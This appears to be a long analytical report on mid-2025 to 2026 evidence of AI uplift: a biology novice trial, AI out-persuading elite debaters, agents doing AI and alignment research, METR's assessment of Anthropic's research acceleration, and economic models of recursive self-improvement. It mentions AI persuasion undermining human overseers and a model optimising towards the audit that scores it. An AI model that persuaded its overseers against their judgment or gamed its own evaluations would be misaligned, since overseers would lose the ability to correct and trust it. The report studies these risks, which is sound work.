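AI models outperform experts on some written tests of biology, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. But laboratory work also takes manual skill that written tests don't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

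Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. This gives no sign that AI helped, but nine successes are too few to rule it out. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Other results also hint at a benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

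Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle the equipment. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a novice could hardly notice. Between the second and the eighth week, the AI users came to find the AI less helpful, while the people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

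The trial is evidence against the claim that the chatbots of mid-2025 had made virus-building easy for beginners. It also fits the view that the need for hands-on experiments will slow AI's effects on science. It offers little reassurance about later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

### Persuasion

AI did much better at a task that consists entirely of writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. These experiments tested whether AI can replace an expert, not whether it makes the expert better. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about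 a non-political topic.

The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

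The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it sent nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and whether the claims were true made little difference.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more per person and Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more. Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect on opinion or any effect on donations.

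This is good evidence that AI already beats experts at something with political consequences, and it should worry anyone who relies on human overseers to resist a misaligned AI's arguments. It is weaker evidence of superhuman insight, because the advantage came from volume. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers for a median of 14 minutes, whereas most voters can end the conversation.

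### Agents as AI researchers

AI research is the most important kind of work for the question of superintelligence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. These were case studies, without random assignment. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble what a model has seen before. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments.

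The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. But the human authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, dropped them after small, weak tests and wrote up negative results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers inside the system rejected every draft they saw, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. The team also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions. It spent the whole budget in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

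The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, and the paper warns that such views could have affected the design. The study also had no human comparison. The original authors had spent months on their papers, and a good researcher with six days might also have failed. Still, the unspent budgets suggest that time was not the main problem.

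Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the same model and got a far more favorable result in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from an Anthropic fellowship program. Teams of five agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small AI models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, averaged over several tests. The agents improved the models on all ten problems, even on tests they had never seen.

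Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers supplied ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as "a direct comparison".

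The repairs may also have done some damage. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check meant to protect general ability only detected drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Another experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement: Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because Sonnet 5 was working towards the same audit that produced the score, the result looks somewhat better than it is.

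Since Opus 4.8 did the research in both main studies, their results probably differ because of the task. The alignment agents had a score to raise, while the agents in the other study had to work out what was worth finding and when to start again. How much these results support a forecast of rapid self-improvement therefore depends on how much of AI research consists of raising measurable scores, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know.

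### Why null results go out of date

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would have more than quadrupled between the start of the biology trial in June 2025 and its publication the following February. The developers in METR's first trial used even older models. A trial may find no uplift because the models of its time lacked the ability, or because the trial was too small to detect an effect. In either case, we can't infer much from the result about a model released a year later.

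Positive results stay valid longer than negative ones. If a model from 2025 can out-argue champion debaters, a stronger successor almost certainly can too, unless its developer restricts it. Anthropic limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues did not test the company's strongest model.

But higher benchmark scores alone do not overturn the old null results. In the biology trial, models that already did very well on written tests gave little practical help, and METR's time horizons are measured mainly on software tasks. Repeating the trials with current models would be more informative, but METR's second attempt shows that this becomes harder once people refuse to work without AI. METR's proposed remedies include shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks that participants don't choose.

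## How much AI speeds up research inside the laboratories

A trial that times people on tasks cannot show how fast a whole company improves its models. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still spend the afternoon waiting for an experiment to finish on scarce chips. AI companies have the data to measure their overall pace, but they have to consider investors, rivals and regulators when they describe it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine much of its own data. METR's report of 5 November is the most detailed outside evidence so far on whether AI is already speeding up AI development.

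### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of what Anthropic provided, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation, records of how efficient the algorithms had become, headcounts, spending on AI agents and staff surveys from individual teams. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times on a range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis, so METR depended partly on the company's own experts.

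According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has no direct financial stake in the result, but it needs the companies' goodwill to do this kind of study again.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In its summary, published in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that most of the project's staff hold this view but that they still disagreed among themselves. METR had reasons not to expect such a speedup, since new improvements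 tend to get harder to find and progress depends heavily on more computation. A clear acceleration would therefore probably require a large increase in something else, which METR now thinks is mostly AI.

### A steeper line

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's public index. It also covers models that Anthropic has not released. METR estimated that the AECI score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

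METR divides one slope by the other, so the arbitrary size of a point cancels out. But METR still has to assume that a point gained at the top of the scale represents as much progress as one gained lower down.

A few recent models strongly affect the later slope. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones that Anthropic finished training in July (METR's "Model 2"), August or September ("Model 3"), and September or October ("Model 4"). Anthropic had put its acceleration at 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanies a new model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models. Almost every version still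 gave a pace of about double, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with a particular focus on risks from AI.

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. With only a year of data, a jump followed by growth at the old rate can look like a steeper line. Once Ord allows for the jump, he gets an acceleration of only 1.4, which is below the interval for the AECI but inside METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3. The narrower AECI interval accounts for scatter around a line with a bend in it, but not for the possibility that a bend is the wrong shape. Scores from more models would help settle the question, because growth would return to the old rate after a one-off jump but stay faster if the slope had changed.

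### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. Anthropic uses more computation every year, but it already did before October 2025, so computation could explain the faster progress only if its growth had sped up. This does not rule out Ord's objection, because computation can grow steadily on average while the amount used to train each new model rises in large steps.

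METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR stresses that the 80% estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

Progress sped up at around the time that Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is some evidence that AI contributed. But METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The stronger argument is that the acceleration lasted. 80,000 Hours reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but could not explain why it continued.

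In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported half that a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the company. An earlier system card had reported a median productivity multiplier of 2 and a mean above 3 for heavy users. On the forum LessWrong, the contributor wunan doubted even those figures because perceived and measured speed had differed in METR's first trial.

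Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, overall progress might only double. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast, and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. The work then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or just under half, of the original time, so the company moves about twice as fast. If AI did its share instantly, the company would still move only 2.2 times as fast as it did originally. To go much faster, it would have to shrink the other 45%, for example by using AI to choose better experiments so that it needed fewer.

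People still make those choices. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. One researcher described finding promising directions simply by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR's view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This fits the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents handled all the engineering but gave up on good ideas too early.

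METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop the acceleration. It saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computation for training and experiments would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months, and it could not rule out much faster progress within six months. METR is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge whether METR looked in the right places. The finding is therefore considerably weaker than the measurement of past growth. METR found no serious obstacle in 11 weeks, which is some reason to expect none, but the obstacles that matter may only appear once progress is faster.

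### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

METR lists three reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The AECI consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and progress on vaguer work may have sped up less. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a normal pace afterwards would look like an acceleration.

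It also lists reasons why the true figure may be higher. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and AI was taking over more research tasks, which could speed up progress further. The AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. For example, AI's scores on mathematical tests have not accelerated much, as 80,000 Hours notes, yet in the same period models began to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

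The emphasis on verifiable tasks matters most for forecasting. If models improve twice as fast at engineering but no faster at deciding which question deserves a month of computation, progress could double and then level off, limited by human judgment. METR says it is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broad, loosely specified tasks.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed material. It disclosed that they did, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for a question this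 important.

Full publication would have let other experts propose their own interpretations of the hidden evidence, though it would not have settled everything. Much of that evidence can be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations are very unsure how to fit it together.

McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that revealing what drives the acceleration would hurt Anthropic commercially and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision, though it is still weighing the pros and cons.

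His argument is persuasive for the details of a training method, but less so for an outline of METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, since a rival gains little from learning that Anthropic does not expect to run out of data. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a redaction protects a secret or avoids embarrassment. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting a report at all. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version, an idea he takes from the journalist Kelsey Piper. If legislators or a second evaluator read it in confidence, the public would no longer depend on METR alone, and Anthropic's rivals would learn nothing.

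The redactions have also shifted the public argument towards the AECI, because it is the main evidence that critics can see. When Ord published his estimate of 1.4, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR also says that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Nobody outside the two organizations can check Shlegeris's reply. Readers who trust METR's judgment have good reason to prefer a figure near 2, but 1.4 remains a real possibility based on the published data alone.

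METR's result is somewhat more credible because its team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risks, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year and later said he had been seriously wrong.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a set of voluntary rules for dangerous capabilities, and its current version took effect in July. One of its thresholds applies when AI dramatically accelerates progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more computation or other inputs. By the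 time it reaches this threshold, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development.

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly in the second half of 2026. The last two statements in the table come from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
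| August | Public risk report | Progress has sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Progress has sped up by at least 1.5 |
| 2 November | Amended stock-market filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | The company has met the threshold |

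According to 80,000 Hours, METR checked the August statement against Anthropic's private numbers and got 1.97. The statement was literally correct because the figure was below 2, but a reader would hardly have guessed that the company was within 2% of its own limit. METR reviewed both the public and private versions of the August report and, as quoted by KSL, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

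In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in the series, Anthropic's February report on the risks from automated research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal tests and monitoring. METR later estimated that by October AI was speeding up research substantially without having automated it completely. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic concedes that it has not always recognized a significant acceleration immediately and may fail to do so again, as UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*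 reports.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also uses the same figures to calculate how soon superintelligence could follow, which requires further assumptions about how the acceleration reinforces itself. The published numbers leave some room for doubt about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, and its interval includes values both above and below 2. METR also compares the present pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that baseline is faster than METR's average, Anthropic's present pace would be less than double it.

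These doubts matter less because the first condition includes the word "expect". In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic based its statement that it had met the threshold on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that this is consistent with the Mythos 5.2 system card from the day before, since the card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. But it is hard for outsiders to verify that a threshold has been met when no existing model has to meet it. On 5 November McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its progress within weeks, including where it stood against the policy and what new safety measures it would take.

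Anthropic did not immediately announce new measures after the threshold was crossed. The filing said only that the company was evaluating the implications. A week earlier, it had told investors that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering policy changes to keep people in control. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original October filing as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

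These documents are for people who may buy Anthropic's shares. Anthropic wants to disclose its risks in case investors sue later, and the risk that AI speeds up research also attracts investors. Admitting that AI is doubling the pace of research is therefore less against Anthropic's interests than it might seem, and METR's estimate is better evidence that the doubling is real.

### How the companies measure automated research

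Well before METR's assessment, Anthropic published simpler measures of how much work its models do. In June it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025.

Both figures show that people at Anthropic work very differently than they did two years ago, but they are weak evidence of the pace of progress. AI makes code cheap, so engineers will write programs that nobody would have paid for before, and in METR's first trial more code did not mean faster work. A METR note is titled "Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x". The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, so a logarithmic conversion like the one in the title would turn eight times as much code into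 a little more than twice the productivity. That is much closer to METR's later estimate of overall progress than to the staff's twelvefold figure.

Another measure, of responsibility instead of volume, is the share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude "leads", with people supervising. Anthropic estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The measure is more relevant to recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may misjudge how much of the thinking came from the person who gave it the task. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates the trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The first quarter of the work was probably the easiest to hand over, so a rise over six months is weak evidence of how quickly the rest will follow.

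OpenAI measures its progress by the kind of worker that AI can replace. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Its next goal is to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it.

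Ramez Naam draws a much less dramatic conclusion from OpenAI's data. He estimates, as described earlier, that its agents reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 16 minutes. He also sees no acceleration in the company's record on real research tasks. If the agents were doing the work of an intern who needs days for a task, he would expect them to succeed more often without help on much shorter tasks, and to improve faster on those tasks.

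Naam's figure and METR's can both be right. Naam's measures what an agent can finish alone at a high success rate, while METR's measures how fast a company improves its models with people and agents working together. Agents that often fail alone can still speed up the people who supervise them. OpenAI and Anthropic may also differ, and METR's result covers only Anthropic. A study of OpenAI with the same access would show whether the doubling holds there too.

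### Why public models can look on trend

Epoch's public index, which tracks the best released models, has risen fairly steadily since 2024, with nothing like the doubling that METR found for Anthropic since October 2025. This is partly because the two measurements cover different models. Mowshowitz notes that if we had only Anthropic's released models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models make that hard to argue because they continue the steeper trend.

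Release delays alone can produce this difference. If a company tests a model for four months before releasing it, the public trend speeds up four months after the internal one. At first only one or two released models reflect the change, too few to distinguish faster growth from a lucky result. A company that holds back its strongest models for safety reasons lengthens the delay, and outsiders may then see a slowdown while progress inside the company speeds up. Companies can also use far more computation to run a model than a customer would pay for, so even a released model may achieve more for its developer than for anyone else.

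The other part of the explanation is that Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, so one company can double its pace by catching up with a rival without making the overall record rise any faster. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with competitors' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals had. If catching up explains much of the acceleration, Anthropic should slow down now that it is at or near the front, because it can no longer copy what has worked elsewhere. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the question using public data and expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but according to 80,000 Hours, he came away convinced by it.

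## Economic models of self-improving AI

METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but the finding covers one company over one year and doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. Better AI gives researchers more help, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. The same opposing effects occur in other fields, from agriculture to semiconductors. Economists have long had a model of them, and several have now adapted it to AI research.

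### The basic model

Let A be the efficiency of algorithms. It doubles when developers need only half as much computation to train an equally good model. Let E be the research effort that goes into better algorithms. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, A grows at the rate

c · E^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures what extra effort achieves. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces progress at only half the rate once A has doubled.

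With a fixed number of researchers, progress therefore slows. Companies have sustained progress by hiring more people and buying more chips. When A grows at a steady rate, the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. Researchers can use this to estimate λ/β from past data.

AI can supply the research effort itself. If AI can do everything a human researcher does, and more efficient algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more copies of it, then effort rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so growth speeds up when λ/β is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. Good left this condition out of his 1965 argument.

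The table shows this for β = 1 and a first doubling of nine months, which is close to the historical pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026.

| λ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
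| 1.2 | 0.87 | 4.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 7.5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 23 years |

With λ at 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that A becomes infinite in under six years. No real algorithm can do that, so something outside the formula has to end the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use "intelligence explosion" only for the mathematical infinity. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without growth in staff or chips, and note that it may stop. Even if it does, a few doublings of A could produce much more capable AI.

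### Computation as a second input

Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and more AI labour does not supply the chips for this. Effort then depends on both labour L, whether human or AI, and the computation K available for experiments. The simplest way to combine them, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, is

E = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

where γ is the weight of computation. If AI makes L rise in step with A while K stays fixed, effort rises only as A^(1−γ), and the condition for acceleration tightens to (1−γ)λ/β > 1. With equal weights and β = 1, λ now has to exceed 2. At λ = 1.2, which produced an explosion before, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take 35 years.

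The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that labour can always substitute for computation, with diminishing returns. For example, researchers can design experiments more carefully or try ideas on small models first. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how far this can go, and is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for other values. If σ is above 1, AI labour replaces computation well enough that the original condition, λ/β > 1, applies again. If σ is below 1, fixed computation caps research effort, and growth can accelerate without limit only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an intelligence explosion without AI.

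But the ceiling may be far above the present level. With equal weights, effort can at most double if σ is 0.5, but can rise up to 16-fold if σ is 0.8. So a shortage of computation could prevent an endless explosion and still allow a large burst of progress first.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and computation between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that staff and computation substitute easily for each other. But the best models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive even as computation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count such experiments instead of raw computation, their estimate of σ is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate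 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

So the same data point to an explosion or rule one out, depending on how the researcher counts computation. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate some wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. If the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, which suggests that outsiders know little about the ratio. The data also come from a period when AI did hardly any of the research, so they describe how well people can replace computation.

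People can be a bottleneck too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research as a collection of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. Tadepalli proves that even unlimited computation cannot raise research capacity above

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the human workforce and σ, below 1, now measures how well progress on one task can replace progress on another. With σ at 0.5, AI that does half the tasks can raise capacity at most fourfold, and AI that does 90% of them can raise it 100-fold. To go further, AI has to learn the remaining tasks. Running more cheaply won't help, so an explosion requires AI to become both more capable and more efficient.

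### Cotra's calculation

In her essay of 6 November, Cotra infers from METR's result how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. She measures capability by effective compute, which grows at the combined rate of growth in training computation and improvement in algorithms. Since METR is confident that training computation did not grow faster than before, faster algorithmic progress must account for the whole acceleration.

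Suppose computation and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of growth. If computation still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three from algorithms, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the growth, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

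She next assumes that labour and computation matter equally to the discovery of better algorithms, in a Cobb-Douglas function. The pace of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. These figures depend heavily on the weights. If labour had two thirds of the weight, about 3 to 5 times the labour would be enough, and if it had one third, 8 to 27 times would be needed. If σ were 0.5 instead of 1, no amount of extra labour could make discovery three times as fast. METR's result is therefore some evidence against such a strict bottleneck, provided the result is right and computation for experiments did not grow unusually fast.

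Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to sustain the doubled pace. After several months, she thinks, researchers may need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, getting ten days of work done in a day. Giving each researcher a team of ten would achieve less, because people in teams have to coordinate.

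She calls the figure very uncertain but notes that it fits the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak confirmation, because METR largely discounted those polls and because other reasonable weights for labour would have produced a figure anywhere from three to nearly thirty.

To get from this past acceleration to superintelligence within a year, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" assumes that the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the researchers who build still better ones. A simple example, cruder than a real forecast, shows how this can lead to such an early date. Anthropic has just made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at the old rate. If its pace doubles with each further block of progress of that size, the next block takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so any number of further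 blocks would fit into a single year.

The result depends on how much shorter each block gets. If each block took 0.87 times as long as the last, the next five would take 3.4 years, compared with five years if the pace stayed at twice the old rate. METR's published scores cannot distinguish well between these cases, because one increase in the rate does not show that another will follow.

Cotra makes the extrapolation conditional and calls it "naive". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that she agrees the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Her forecast also holds only if faster progress on well-specified tasks carries over to everything else superintelligence would have to do. The labour speed-up calculation does not depend on this, so it could be about right even if superintelligence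 is decades away.

### How strong the feedback is

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They find that software has probably improved faster, which would put λ/β above 1. If so, the first AI that can fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, even without more computing power. But the computing power used for experiments also grew over that period, so counting only researchers may credit them with progress that came from extra chips. Forethought lists the fixed supply of computing power as a major obstacle.

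The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a more sceptical conclusion from spending data. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is good evidence that β is positive, but by itself it doesn't rule out an explosion, which depends on whether λ is larger than β.

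Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop with AI at its present level instead of assuming that AI can already replace researchers. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

(λ/β) × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They set λ/β at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Epoch's data imply that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, meaning each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

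Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to that threshold by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model found no clear gain in productivity. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, or 60% of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. The true value is probably lower, because people overestimate their gains and because labour is only one of the inputs to research. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

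Their result could easily have been the opposite. They list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. With tenfold progress and the same growth in effort, λ/β would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But λ/β may instead be lower than 1, because effort may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

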